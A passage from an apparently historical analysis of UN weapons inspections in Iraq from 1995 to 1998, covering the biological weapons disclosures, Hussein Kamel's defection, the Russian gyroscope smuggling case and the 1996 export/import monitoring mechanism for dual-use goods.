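For months Iraq refused to discuss the evidence. In May 1995 it told UNSCOM's deputy chairman that it could resolve the biological questions, but only once UNSCOM agreed that all the other files were closed. Ekéus brought biological specialists to Baghdad at the end of the month, but Iraqi officials would not meet them. Tariq Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq cooperated only to get the sanctions lifted, and that it would deal with biology in late June if the prospects for that looked good.

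In his next report, dated 20 June, Ekéus gave Iraq part of what it wanted by stating that most of the required work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete. He also reported that governments had sent UNSCOM more documents that strengthened the evidence of a biological weapons programme. On 30 June Aziz told him that Iraq had found enough positive elements in the report to take up the biological issue. The next day, Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral account that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme from April 1986 to September 1990 and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They denied that Iraq had put either agent into weapons.

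Iraq timed its disclosure about biology with the oil embargo in mind, but it had to say something because UNSCOM would not report that Iraq had complied while the medium was missing. The import figures also influenced what Iraq said. When UNSCOM's experts read a draft of the written declaration later in July, they strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and medium consumption so that they would seem to explain the missing tons. UNSCOM had published its estimate of the gap in April, so Iraq knew what total its new account had to reach.

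### Hussein Kamel's defection and the documents

General Hussein Kamel Hassan, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods. He left Baghdad on 7 August 1995, and Jordan gave him asylum. Iraq had made its admission about Al Hakam five weeks earlier, so his defection did not prompt it, but Iraq disclosed far more after he left.

On 4 August Iraq had given Ekéus a formal declaration that repeated the July account. It had also threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council made progress towards lifting the sanctions by 31 August. After Kamel left, Aziz withdrew the deadline on 14 August. According to a United Nations report of October 1995, Iraq told Ekéus on 17 August to disregard the declaration and blamed Kamel for hiding information from UNSCOM and from Iraq's own leaders. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum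 toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin, a poison produced by fungi, and had deployed them at four locations in January 1991.

Iraq had still not handed over any documents, and Ekéus complained about this publicly on 20 August as he prepared to leave. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general asked him to stop at a farm on his way to the airfield, saying that it had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and forbidden hardware. The papers came to well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme.

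Iraq's new account also described the history of Al Hakam. Iraq selected the site in March 1988, the same year it imported the 39 tons, and modelled it on the chemical weapons plant at Muthanna. In November 1988 it moved nine fermenters there from its veterinary research laboratories. It also sought larger fermenters abroad and signed a contract for a 5,000-litre one, but could not get an export licence. Production of botulinum toxin began in April 1989 and of anthrax in May. In 1990 the plant made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM warned that all these figures came from Iraq and that it had not yet verified them.

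Import records had not led UNSCOM to everything described here. From November 1990, Iraq also made botulinum toxin in the six fermenters of its foot-and-mouth disease vaccine plant at Daura, producing about 5,400 litres of concentrate in about ten weeks. Purchase records for a working vaccine plant would have raised no suspicion.

In a December 1995 report, UNSCOM wrote that the disclosures confirmed what it had long believed from its own analysis and inspections, and had saved it a great deal of time. This is largely fair for biology, since UNSCOM had published its accusation four months before Kamel left, but it is less convincing for chemical weapons. In June, Ekéus had told the Council that UNSCOM was confident it had a good overall picture of the chemical programme. Iraq then claimed to have made the nerve agent VX only on a laboratory scale, in 1987 and 1988. The farm documents showed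 that the VX programme had begun by May 1985 and continued until December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced the agent on an industrial scale. The documents also revealed at least $100 million of purchases for Muthanna that Iraq had never declared, so UNSCOM's picture of Iraq's imports had been much less complete than it thought.

The missile accounts had a different flaw. Iraq had imported 819 Soviet Scud missiles and claimed to have secretly destroyed 89 of them in 1991, but the true number was 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide missile tests and its production of engines. Even an accurate import balance can miss what a country makes at home. By October 1997, according to a United Nations report, UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 missiles, in part by identifying numbered engine components in the wreckage. But it still had no verifiable balance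 for many of the components that Iraq had produced or bought for its own missiles.

It is hard to judge how much of this came from Kamel. Ekéus met him in Jordan on the way home, and UNSCOM reported only that he had provided useful information. The Iraqi government itself supplied the new account and directed Ekéus to the farm, probably because it no longer knew what UNSCOM was about to learn and wanted to disclose the information before Kamel did. Inspectors had noticed the same reaction, on a much smaller scale, when they questioned Iraq about its suppliers.

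Iraq still did not disclose everything. The boxes contained nothing from the headquarters of its military industry or from the Ministry of Defence archives. In February 1996, UNSCOM's experts judged that Iraq's agent production figures for the years before 1990 were too low, and they thought Iraq was still changing its numbers to fit whatever UNSCOM had just discovered. Without reliable production figures, UNSCOM could not tell how much growth medium Iraq had used.

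### The gyroscopes

A missile's gyroscopes sense changes in its orientation so that the guidance system can keep it on course. Ekéus told the Middle East Quarterly that they were a bottleneck for Iraq's military industry in building missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. This made them the kind of item UNSCOM wanted import checks to focus on.

By October 1995 UNSCOM had learned that Iraq was again ordering equipment for its missile factories, some of it through middlemen and front companies. Iraq admitted importing some goods without telling the 661 Committee. It said many of the orders were for the Ababil-100, a missile with a permitted range of 100 to 150 kilometres, and in most cases falsely claimed to have bought the goods inside Iraq.

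Jordan then intercepted a large shipment of guidance parts on its way to Iraq. Reports of the seizure differ. The Independent described 120 guidance packages found at Amman airport in November 1995, while the journalist Alan George reported 115 gyroscopes and accelerometers seized in October. *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov 1998), the most detailed account of where the parts came from, gives a total of 800 sold. Orlov, a researcher at a Moscow policy institute, relied partly on anonymous sources and the middleman's own account, so the details need some caution.

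According to Orlov, the parts came from submarine-launched missiles that an institute near Moscow was dismantling under an arms-reduction treaty. The middleman, a Palestinian trader with a Jordanian passport, took about ten samples to Jordan in June 1995 and then to Iraq. In August the institute sold the rest to an obscure Russian company set up with forged documents. The sale needed no export licence because it was between two Russian firms. The shipping papers listed the gyroscopes as "micromotors", Moscow customs let them through, and an airliner took them to Amman. By then Kamel, who had given the trader his first large order, had fled, and nobody in Baghdad was expecting the cargo.

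In December Iraq publicly denied that it had bought or ordered any such parts, but on 9 December divers working for UNSCOM had recovered six missile instruments, four of them gyroscopes, from the bed of the Tigris near Baghdad. Their serial numbers helped to identify where they came from. A Russian ambassador at first denied that they were Russian. After Ekéus visited Moscow in February 1996, Russian diplomats dropped that denial and said only that their government had not been involved. Orlov reports that Russian experts later found all six instruments unusable, mainly because workers had removed them roughly from the missiles.

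UNSCOM sent a team to Baghdad in January 1996, and the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) gives its findings. Some of the missile parts had reached Iraq in July 1995, and others were waiting in a free port in Jordan along with test equipment. UNSCOM judged that such components belong in missiles with ranges of thousands of kilometres. Two Iraqi investigations had confirmed that Iraqi authorities and missile facilities acquired the parts through the middleman, who was living in Iraq. He admitted to several contracts for missile parts and to receiving large sums from the Iraqi government. The head of a major missile establishment said that he had destroyed everything he received in August 1995 and had told the authorities twice, in August and October. The government told UNSCOM nothing until mid-December, after Jordan had seized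 the shipment.

In this report, UNSCOM held Iraq's authorities and missile establishments responsible for the purchase, which they made through the middleman. Orlov adds that Iraqi intelligence officers befriended the trader after he sold Iraq confidential data from computers looted in occupied Kuwait, and that the trader later met Kamel. Orlov does not name his sources, so his evidence for this is weaker than UNSCOM's evidence on the purchase. An earlier Russian account on the website of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes a version in which Iraq suspected a political trap and sent the container back to Jordan. That version does not fit well with what Iraq's own investigations found.

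Neither trade records nor factory monitoring appears to have revealed the shipment. Orlov doubted that Jordanian customs officers could have recognised the parts without a tip. By one account from inside UNSCOM, Israel had warned the commission early in November that Iraq was trying to import Russian gyroscopes. UNSCOM's cameras in the missile plants worked well for their purpose, and in the spring and early summer of 1995 they showed Iraqi staff running engine-making machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using. But UNSCOM already knew about those machines and had cameras in place to watch them. It had no such view of a few small instruments passing from a trader to a factory director.

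UNSCOM succeeded in the growth medium case because TSMID had bought openly from sellers who kept accurate shipment records, which UNSCOM could compare with Iraq's declared needs years later. The buyer of the gyroscopes had strong reason to hide the purchase, and the seller had disguised it as a domestic sale. A duty to report the export in advance would have produced a report only if the Russian authorities had known the gyroscopes were being exported. They opened a criminal case in April 1996, but a new criminal code took effect in January 1997. Orlov writes that the new code set no punishment for illegally exporting equipment for this kind of missile, and the investigators closed the case.

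## The export/import mechanism of 1996: how a shipment was reported and followed

UNSCOM had confronted Iraq over its growth medium seven years after the sale. In 1996 the Security Council began requiring Iraq and its supplier states to report such purchases before the goods left the seller.

The Council had asked for such a system in 1991, when Resolution 715 approved the monitoring plans and told the 661 Committee, UNSCOM and the IAEA to work out together how to monitor future sales to Iraq of goods relevant to the weapons ban. This took them more than four years, including about two years of consultations with experts from the Council's permanent members and other states. The German ambassador Tono Eitel, who by then chaired the 661 Committee, sent the Council the agreed text (UN document S/1995/1017) in *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (Eitel, 1995). An accompanying letter from Ekéus explained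 how UNSCOM would apply the text inside Iraq.

On 27 March 1996, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for the *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996), usually known as Resolution 1051. It approved what UN documents call the export/import mechanism. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duty to report was binding on every state.

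### Lists that customs officers could use

A government can report listed goods only if its officials recognise them. The annexes to UNSCOM's monitoring plan described many items in general terms. This suited inspectors, who could examine a machine and ask what it was for, but customs officers often have only an invoice and a crate. UNSCOM therefore rewrote the chemical, biological and missile annexes with help from international experts, and published them on 17 March in the UN Security Council's *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995). Ekéus described them as more precise versions of the old annexes, with no material change in what they covered.

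The chemical annex had 63 entries for dual-use chemicals, most with the registry number that identifies a substance whatever its trade name. Reactor vessels were on the list if they held at least 50 litres and every surface touching the chemicals was corrosion-resistant. A footnote named the materials that counted as corrosion-resistant, including glass linings and particular nickel alloys.

The biological annex had a general list and an appendix with more precise descriptions. The general list covered "pharmaceutical milling equipment", for example, while the appendix covered mills that could grind to 10 microns or less, a figure an official can look up in a catalogue.

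| Item | General list (Iraq reports) | Appendix (Iraq and supplier states report) |
|---|---|---|
| Fermenters | all fermentation vessels for growing microorganisms or making toxins, with components | fermenters and specially designed components |
| Flask shakers for growing microorganisms | all sizes | total flask capacity above 5 litres |
| Chromatography equipment, which separates out a product | all equipment for preparing material | columns above 2 litres |
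| Microorganisms, by World Health Organization risk group | groups II, III and IV | groups III and IV, the more dangerous |

The two lists matter because Iraq and its suppliers had different reporting duties. Under paragraph 12 of the mechanism, Iraq had to report everything in the annexes, whether described generally or specifically. Under paragraph 13, supplier governments had to report only the specifically identified items, which in biology meant the appendix. The biological annex had also limited Iraq's import reports to the appendix, but Resolution 1051 tied Iraq's duty to paragraph 12, which extended it to the general list.

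The drafters wanted to spare governments an undue reporting burden and keep the volume of data manageable. Having only Iraq report items found solely on the general list also made practical sense, since Iraq knew what it wanted a small shaker for and a foreign customs service did not. But for those items, UNSCOM would have no second report to compare with Iraq's. Fermenters and bulk growth medium were in the appendix, so both Iraq and the exporting government had to report the goods that had caused most trouble in biology.

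The United Nations' *Handbook for notifications of exports to Iraq* (1996), two volumes of procedures, forms and lists, also gave governments a compendium of definitions. The definitions had the same legal status as the annexes, which made it harder to argue that a given tank was not a fermenter.

### Notification instead of licensing

The 1996 mechanism collected information about intended sales, and a supplier that had reported a permitted item did not need the Joint Unit's approval to ship it. Its drafters decided against an international licensing system, in which an authority approves or refuses each sale. Both their text and the resolution state that the mechanism is "not a regime for international licensing".

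The record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996), gives several reasons for this choice. One was Iraq's right to buy what it needs for economic and social development, which the resolution protects and the delegates of Egypt and Indonesia both stressed. Egypt added that nothing in the text should endanger Iraq's sovereignty, and it was uneasy that the Council had set no time limit on the mechanism, which it considered unprecedented.

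Supplier states also protected their own interests. Russia's delegate welcomed the way the negotiations had strengthened the mechanism's character as purely a system of notification. One clause said the mechanism must not impair other non-proliferation arrangements, and he took this to mean that it set no precedent. Each government could decide how to get the information from its companies, by national licences or otherwise, and could forbid more than the Council did.

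Italy's delegate argued that once the country had complied, the mechanism would serve Iraq's interests by encouraging foreign companies to trade with it.

The best argument for notification was that the UN had inspectors in Iraq. The drafters thought the mechanism could be effective without a check on every import, provided that UNSCOM and the IAEA could inspect anywhere in the country, and they noted that no other export control was backed by such inspection rights. A licensing officer has to predict what a buyer will do with a fermenter, and could not have foreseen Iraq's later transfers of civilian equipment to its biological programme. Notification allowed the import and gave inspectors a reason to keep visiting the fermenter. But a notice stops nothing by itself, so without inspectors to act on it the mechanism would only have recorded imports.

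A few kinds of goods still required prior consent. With narrow exceptions, UNSCOM's plan prohibited some items to Iraq, including chemicals with hardly any use except in weapons. To import one under an exception, Iraq first had to obtain UNSCOM's consent and pass it to the supplier, whose government attached it to its own report. For emergency vaccines, Iraq could notify UNSCOM at the time of import. The IAEA's nuclear plan required the IAEA or the 661 Committee to approve transfers to Iraq, and the mechanism was to replace that requirement once sanctions ended.

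### One fermenter from order to use

Suppose that an Iraqi vaccine plant orders a fermenter from a foreign manufacturer, at a time when the embargo no longer covers such goods.

Iraq reports first, and the biological annex requires it to give at least 60 days' notice before importing a fermenter. The mechanism encourages Iraq to file as early in the deal as it can. The form describes the fermenter and gives the exporter and its country, the point and time of entry, the Iraqi organisation buying the fermenter, the site where it will go and its intended use there. Iraq hands the form to the Baghdad Centre, where an office of export/import specialists acts as a clearing house and forwards it to the Joint Unit in New York.

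UNSCOM and the IAEA jointly staff the Joint Unit. The drafters put it at UN Headquarters because more governments have representatives there than anywhere else, and because with a single address, a government doesn't have to work out which of the two bodies deals with its goods. The unit gives the purchase a designator number, which everyone uses from then on. Iraq has to tell the manufacturer this number and make sure the manufacturer understands its part in the process. Without a shared number, clerks might mistake one tank for two if Iraq wrote "fermenter" on its form and the seller wrote "stainless-steel culture vessel".

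The manufacturer then informs its government, which fills in a separate form in English or French, using standard trade descriptions. The government reports in two stages, according to the United Nations' *Sanctions Committee Agrees on Export/Import Mechanism for Iraq* (1995). It first reports that the company intends to supply the fermenter, and later confirms the export and gives the means of transport, the port of entry into Iraq and the site of use. If the buyer, the route or the quantity changes in the meantime, both sides have to correct what they told the Joint Unit.

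The Joint Unit now has two accounts of one fermenter from parties with different interests. If the seller's government names a laboratory outside Baghdad and Iraq names the vaccine plant, the unit has a discrepancy to pursue. Iraq had bought a fermenter for Al Hakam with a certificate that named a different site. Comparing accounts might have exposed that deception, but only if Iraq had given the Joint Unit the true address. If Iraq had told the seller and the Joint Unit the same false story, the forms would have matched, and an inspector would have had to go to the named site to discover that the fermenter wasn't there.

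Iraq submits another declaration when the fermenter arrives. It must keep full files of contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit at the point of entry and at the National Monitoring Directorate. Copies travel with the fermenter to the plant, which must also keep the technical documents available to inspectors. Inspectors can therefore check the cargo against the papers if they stop the lorry on the road, and check the machine against its specifications if they visit the plant a year later.

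Inspectors tag the fermenter at the plant and add it to the site's protocol. It is then subject to the same checks and rules as the equipment UNSCOM tagged in 1994, including the rule that Iraq must give 30 days' warning before moving it.

Iraq did not always give notice before moving equipment. When UNSCOM had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996, it let Iraq keep three tagged industrial chillers for use in hospitals. According to a United Nations report of October 1996, Iraq moved one of them without notice and, when UNSCOM asked, said it was going to the production lines of an industrial plant. UNSCOM put a camera on the chiller at its new location, and in September Iraq asked permission to send all three to hospitals. The tag and the notice rule worked as intended in this case, because UNSCOM knew which machine had moved and what Iraq had promised to do with it.

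If Iraq sells the fermenter abroad, even after modifying it, it has to report that too, so that the inspectors' records still match the equipment in Iraq.

### When a report is missing

In a December 1995 statement, the committee claimed "a degree of self-verification" for reports from two sources. How much inspectors can learn by comparing the reports depends on who has reported.

| Who reports the shipment | What the Joint Unit learns | What an inspection adds |
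|---|---|---|
| Iraq and the supplier state | Whether the two descriptions, quantities and destinations agree | Whether the item is at the declared site, and what the site does with it |
| Iraq only | What Iraq says it is buying, with no outside confirmation | The real type, size and number of the items, and often a maker's name to follow up |
| The supplier state only | That Iraq has not declared a purchase, and what the purchase is | Where the item went, starting from the port and the site named by the supplier state |
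| Neither | Nothing, unless a third party passes on information | The only direct chance of finding the item |

A report from Iraq alone could be innocent, because the item might be only on Iraq's list, which was longer than the suppliers', or the supplier's government might be slow or unprepared. A report from the supplier alone was more serious, since Iraq had to report everything on the longer list and had to file first. The last row describes the gyroscopes of 1995, which both the buyer and the seller wanted to hide.

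Paragraph 10 contained the mechanism's strictest rule, which covered unreported imports. If inspectors found an imported item in Iraq that Iraq or the supplier should have reported but had not, the import counted as a breach of the monitoring plans. It also created a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought the item for prohibited purposes, and Iraq had to give the item up under the same provisions as its forbidden weapons.

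Paragraph 10 gave Iraq more reason to report its imports. UNSCOM no longer had to build a case about what an item was for, as it had done at Al Hakam under the older rules. It needed to show only that the item was on the list and had not been reported. A buyer who stayed silent therefore risked losing the item, while an honest buyer lost little by reporting it. The presumption had no force until someone found the item, so its value depended on how often and how widely inspectors looked.

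Paragraph 10 did not specify what should happen if Iraq reported a shipment and the supplier did not. Iraq had to make sure its suppliers understood the procedure, but it could not compel a foreign government to send a form. The phrase "strong presumption" suggests Iraq could at least try to rebut the charge.

### Borders, transit and warehouses

UNSCOM and the IAEA could inspect any Iraqi point of entry without notice and could make Iraq impound a consignment, unopened, until inspectors had examined it. Ekéus added in his letter that UNSCOM might station staff permanently at border crossings and customs posts if this proved effective. He wrote that how far UNSCOM used its rights would depend on Iraq's cooperation and on what it learned about Iraqi customs procedures. He promised inspections at declared sites and anywhere else in Iraq where there was reason to expect listed goods.

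UNSCOM had already carried out its first export/import inspection in 1995, to examine how Iraq's import system worked in practice. A second, in May 1996, visited facilities that handled imported goods. Both teams wanted to fit the reporting procedures to the way goods really moved.

Goods could also reach Iraq through a third country. An exporter might ship a fermenter to a trader abroad, with papers that did not mention Iraq, and the trader might redirect it in transit. Customs services usually treat goods in transit as never imported into the country they pass through, so neither the exporting country nor the transit country would record an export to Iraq. Paragraph 27 required the transit country to notify the Joint Unit once it received information that Iraq had become the final destination. Paragraph 28 put a similar duty on any government that learned that listed goods in a bonded warehouse,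 where goods are stored before customs duty is due, had been redirected to Iraq.

Both duties depended on the government finding out, and neither paragraph required it to search. But the drafters defined a supplier broadly, as any entity involved in a covered transaction that becomes aware that a controlled item's ultimate destination is Iraq. A broker or a freight company could therefore be a supplier, and its government would then have had to report the sale. A trader could still hide the destination, as long as no official in the transit country asked about it.

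Governments also had to report what they knew about attempts to evade the mechanism or to supply prohibited items, including orders that a company had turned down.

### What the inspectors did with the data

The Joint Unit's files were meant for use inside Iraq. Paragraph 18 had UNSCOM and the IAEA store each report on paper and electronically and compare it with Iraq's declarations and the inspectors' findings. It listed five uses for the information:

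1. Refused exports could point to a forbidden project. If a government had blocked a sale, inspectors could ask why Iraq had wanted the goods.
2. Inspectors could tag equipment as it entered the country, before it had time to disappear.
3. They could check that imported materials were where Iraq said they were.
4. A delivery to an unfamiliar address could reveal a new site that needed monitoring.
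5. Running totals could show that Iraq was importing more of something than its industry, hospitals or farms could use.

The same information helped UNSCOM and the IAEA choose sites to inspect. The fourth use addressed the problem of undeclared sites, which biological inspectors had encountered in 1994. The fifth turned the growth medium calculation into a routine check that inspectors could now do while the shipments were still arriving.

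Under paragraph 29, if the totals looked wrong, UNSCOM or the IAEA would first tell Iraq, through the Joint Unit, and call on it to stop arranging purchases of the goods in question. The Joint Unit would then send a circular note to all states recommending that they make no new commitments to supply Iraq with the goods until further notice. For contracts already signed, UNSCOM or the IAEA would consult the suppliers' governments in confidence. The same procedure applied if the goods were of a quality that Iraq's permitted work could not justify.

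The circular was the closest the mechanism came to a refusal, though it only made a recommendation. Russia's delegate still had "serious questions" about it. He feared double standards, and he suggested that when UNSCOM found a sale excessive, it should show the supplier's government what other countries had already delivered. A government would reasonably want to know this, because its company's order could push Iraq's total over the limit after several competitors had filled theirs. But governments were not supposed to learn what other countries' companies had delivered to Iraq.

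### Secrecy and disputes

A company that reported a sale to Iraq revealed its customer, its product and the timing of the order, information that would have been useful to competitors. The mechanism therefore restricted the information to UNSCOM and the IAEA, as far as this was consistent with their responsibilities under the Security Council's resolutions. Resolution 1051 repeated both the rule and the qualification. Russia wanted firmer guarantees for trade secrets and asked for clearer instructions on the dates, form and content of reports.

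UNSCOM believed that it could keep the files secure only inside the UN Secretariat building, where its space had not grown since 1991 although its staff had trebled. In October 1996 it reported that the lack of space had severely limited the introduction of the mechanism and the hiring of experts for the Joint Unit. The unit had a working computer database, provided by a member state. Money was also tight, because the unit relied on the same uncertain funds as the rest of UNSCOM's work.

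UNSCOM and the IAEA had to share information on goods that fell under both plans and have their own experts judge what a disputed item could do. The drafters said this independence would protect the two bodies from claims of partiality. If they had relied on specialists from one supplier state to classify a rival's exports, the rival could have accused them of favouring its competitor.

If a government and the inspectors still disagreed over whether an item was reportable or prohibited, they were first to try to settle the matter in confidential talks. Either side could then take it to the Security Council or the 661 Committee. Neither UNSCOM nor the IAEA could overrule a government, and they would have struggled to win a dispute with a permanent member of the Council.

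### Designed for the end of sanctions, started under them

The drafters designed the mechanism for a time when Iraq would again be buying from the world. Resolution 715 had asked for a way to monitor "any future sales", which the text of December 1995 interpreted as sales after the Council had eased or lifted sanctions on the listed goods. The mechanism therefore had to exist before the Council took that step. Otherwise, Iraq's factories could have ordered dual-use equipment for months before anyone was ready to count it. France's delegate wanted the mechanism adopted before the Council applied paragraph 22 of the ceasefire resolution, which would end the ban on Iraqi oil.

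In December 1995, the committee announced its agreement and expected the mechanism to start for particular items as the Council decided. Three months later, the Council decided to start it for all listed items while the embargo was still in force.

Dual-use goods were already reaching Iraq, because some civilian supplies that the embargo allowed, such as chlorine for disinfecting drinking water, were also on the lists. According to a United Nations report of April 1996, UNSCOM had long been concerned that items with possible weapons uses were entering the country, and that without timely information it was less able to prevent their misuse. The British delegate expected these imports to grow, because Iraq and the UN were then discussing limited oil sales that would pay for imports. The American delegate thought the mechanism would help at once with the small volume of existing trade.

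The members did not fully agree on when the mechanism would start operating or whether the vote brought the end of sanctions closer. Eitel, speaking for Germany, said that states should apply the mechanism as soon as possible. Russia's delegate said that in practice it could operate only after sanctions had ended, when Iraq began importing dual-use goods, and he hoped that others would appreciate the goodwill Russia had shown. Russia called the vote an important precondition for lifting sanctions. The United States agreed that it was a technical prerequisite but said that only a new Iraqi attitude would bring the end of sanctions closer, and that it still very much doubted Iraq's commitment not to rebuild its weapons.

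While the embargo lasted, anyone who wanted to sell Iraq a listed item still had to apply to the 661 Committee, which could approve or refuse the sale. The committee now had to ask UNSCOM or the IAEA for advice, and to tell them if it approved the sale so that they could arrange to monitor the goods. In effect, the fermenter needed a licence from the committee as well as the notification that followed.

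Iraq had to begin reporting on a date agreed with UNSCOM and the IAEA, no later than 26 May 1996, 60 days after the vote on Resolution 1051. Before then, UNSCOM and the IAEA sent a mission to Baghdad to explain the forms, and UNSCOM set up the first export/import monitoring group at the Baghdad Centre to receive them. Other states would begin reporting once the Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA had told the Council that they were satisfied with states' preparations. Most governments needed time to change their procedures, and some also had to change their laws. The resolution gave UNSCOM and the IAEA 45 days to send every state the information it needed, and the handbook went out on 7 May, four days before the deadline.

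On 18 July Ekéus wrote to the members of the Council and Iraq's former major suppliers. Informal contacts had suggested that a number of states were ready or nearly ready, and he would recommend starting on 1 October unless enough states told him in writing by 15 September that they were not. Only one government replied that it was not ready. The Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA then gave the Council the date in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1996* (1996), and UNSCOM informed all states on 30 September, one day before their duty to report began. The procedure got the mechanism running, but it counted states that did not reply as ready, so a state that had made no arrangements to collect reports from its companies could have passed as ready.

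From late May until October, only Iraq had to file notifications. UNSCOM could inspect the goods Iraq declared, but it had no supplier reports to compare with Iraq's forms. It would have learned of an undeclared shipment only through inspections or from governments that volunteered the information.

By October UNSCOM considered the monitoring structure almost complete. The only important element missing was a criminal law that the monitoring plans required and that Iraq had often promised but not yet passed.

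## The two systems working together, 1996 to 1998

When other states began reporting their sales to Iraq on 1 October 1996, UNSCOM was running out of money. It had spent close to $120 million since 1991, and no government had given it new cash for more than six months. In a United Nations report that October, it warned that it would have to start closing its operations in Iraq in January. Two Gulf states then contributed $5 million, and early in 1997 UNSCOM began to receive its share of the revenue from a new programme of Iraqi oil sales. The same programme paid for many of the dual-use goods that inspectors now had to track.

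### Oil-for-food and the first notifications

In Resolution 986 of April 1995, the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell oil. *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Congressional Research Service's collection of the Council's texts, lists the resolution as a temporary measure for the humanitarian needs of the Iraqi people. Iraq agreed to the terms in May 1996 and resumed its oil exports in December. Under what became known as the oil-for-food programme, Iraq could sell oil up to a set value, and the buyers paid into an account under UN control. A United Nations report on the programme gives the target for three months in the winter of 1997–98 as $1.07 billion.

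Some of the money went to war compensation and the UN's own costs. Iraq spent most of the rest on food, medicine and other civilian supplies. Iraq chose the goods and the sellers, but the 661 Committee checked the contracts, and the UN paid a seller only after independent agents had confirmed that the goods had reached Iraq. The programme also covered hospitals, farms and water treatment. These need chemicals, pumps and laboratory equipment, some of which were on the inspectors' lists.

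Iraq's first notifications, in the summer of 1996, mainly concerned chemicals. By October 1997 the Joint Unit had received notice of some 75 transactions, from Iraq over eighteen months and from other states over twelve months. About 50 more followed in the next six months, most of them under oil-for-food. This brought the total to about 125 in a little under two years, slightly more than one a week.

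Sales under oil-for-food were the easiest kind of trade to follow. The seller had already shown its contract to the committee, because the UN would not otherwise have paid for the goods, so it lost little by reporting the same sale to the Joint Unit. A front company buying guidance parts through a free port needed nobody's approval and had strong reasons to hide the purchase. The 125 transactions show that the forms worked for sellers who were willing to fill them in, but not how much Iraq bought in other ways.

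UNSCOM investigated those other purchases separately. In October 1996 a team visited Iraqi factories and trading companies to examine missile-related buying since 1991. UNSCOM told the Council in a United Nations report of April 1997 that it was still concerned about an undeclared attempt to get foreign help with a key component for forbidden missile engines. Later that year Iraq admitted, after some fifteen months of denial, that its intelligence service had taken part in covert purchases of proscribed material. But when inspectors questioned the head of the service's directorate for clandestine operations in September, he said that his organisation did only research and analysis, which contradicted information UNSCOM had.

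### Sites, tags and visits in October 1997

UNSCOM gave the fullest account of the combined system in an October 1997 United Nations report, a year after suppliers began reporting. The inspection figures below cover the six months before the report.

| | Chemical | Biological | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites under regular monitoring | about 160 | about 90 | 63 |
| Tagged pieces of equipment | 323 | 893 | 143, plus more than 2,000 missile systems |
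| Inspections by the resident group | over 170 | about 240 | over 160 |

The export/import group carried out about 130 more inspections, at border posts and at sites inside Iraq, which brought the total to over 700.

Chemical monitoring had grown fastest, from about 115 facilities in October 1996 to 160 a year later. UNSCOM was applying its lists more completely and knew more about the old weapons programme, and Iraq was rebuilding its chemical industry. Besides tagged items, the chemical group was monitoring several thousand untagged ones and thousands of tons of chemicals, which it could check only by measuring stocks and reading records.

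The missile count included Volga anti-aircraft missiles, which UNSCOM had at first thought it could leave untagged and had monitored only at the main maintenance sites. After August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had been secretly converting them to hit ground targets over 100 kilometres away. UNSCOM decided in January 1996 to tag them all, and by October it had tagged nearly 90 per cent. In May 1997 it also began to require monthly figures on missile components made in Iraq.

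Inspectors visited each monitored site four times a year on average. That was frequent enough for most purposes, but Iraq had produced botulinum toxin at the Daura vaccine plant in only about ten weeks, less than the average gap between visits. The inspectors therefore relied on making their visits unpredictable and on using cameras, samples and plant records to learn what had happened in between. At the time, UNSCOM considered the chemical monitoring system effective for detecting forbidden activity at the sites it covered, but it made no similar claim about biological monitoring.

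From 1996 the IAEA and UNSCOM also sent joint teams to sites that weren't on the list but had the equipment or skills for weapons work, even where there was no sign of such work. By October 1997 they had made more than 40 of these visits, most of them coordinated by the IAEA (United Nations, 1997). The IAEA thought the visits made the whole monitoring plan better at detecting forbidden work.

### Undeclared equipment and the National Monitoring Directorate

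By April 1997 chemical inspectors had found about 200 important pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment, including heat exchangers, glass reactor vessels and distillation columns, and about 800 related items. In biology, UNSCOM had earlier found an undeclared laboratory unit at Tuwaitha, the former centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors later found glass equipment that Iraq had imported for its old chemical weapons programme. UNSCOM had to find all this by visiting sites, because the export/import mechanism covered new purchases and much of Iraq's equipment had arrived years before.

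Some of the omissions may have been careless, but UNSCOM thought much of the fault lay with the National Monitoring Directorate. Inspectors often found that the Directorate had manipulated accurate information from a factory, so UNSCOM received a misleading version. In October 1997 UNSCOM wrote, slightly more cautiously, that the Directorate had "apparently" done this in some instances. It did not publish the factories' versions alongside the Directorate's, so outsiders could not judge how serious the changes were. In April 1998 it was still reporting discrepancies between what sites declared and what the Directorate sent in.

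This made the inspectors' conversations with factory staff more important, and the Directorate controlled those too. It supplied the minders who escorted inspectors and limited the days and hours they were available. Minders interrupted interviews and told staff to give wrong answers or none. Iraq told sites to turn away any inspector without a minder, and it tried to require the Directorate's approval for the release of documents that inspectors found. Under these rules, the Directorate would have known of every visit beforehand and could have withheld papers that contradicted its declarations.

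In smaller incidents, Iraq moved tagged equipment without giving notice, staff could not find the keys to locked rooms, and one site presented different directors-general to two teams. Inventory tags disappeared from two pieces of biological equipment within a short time in 1996, but Iraq dealt with the problem after a reminder. UNSCOM acknowledged that such incidents were few compared with the number of inspections.

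Iraq's interference with UNSCOM's flights was more dangerous. Iraqi officers threatened to shoot down helicopters that did not follow the route they wanted, and Iraqi personnel on board tried to seize the controls. Tariq Aziz wrote in March 1997 that these incidents were not part of a deliberate pattern and that he had told officials to avoid them. In April Ekéus warned him that UNSCOM might no longer be able to call the monitoring system operational if the situation kept getting worse. Aziz replied that Iraq had no objection to monitoring, which was the main basis of its case for ending the oil embargo. That is believable, but Iraq also wanted to decide what the inspectors saw.

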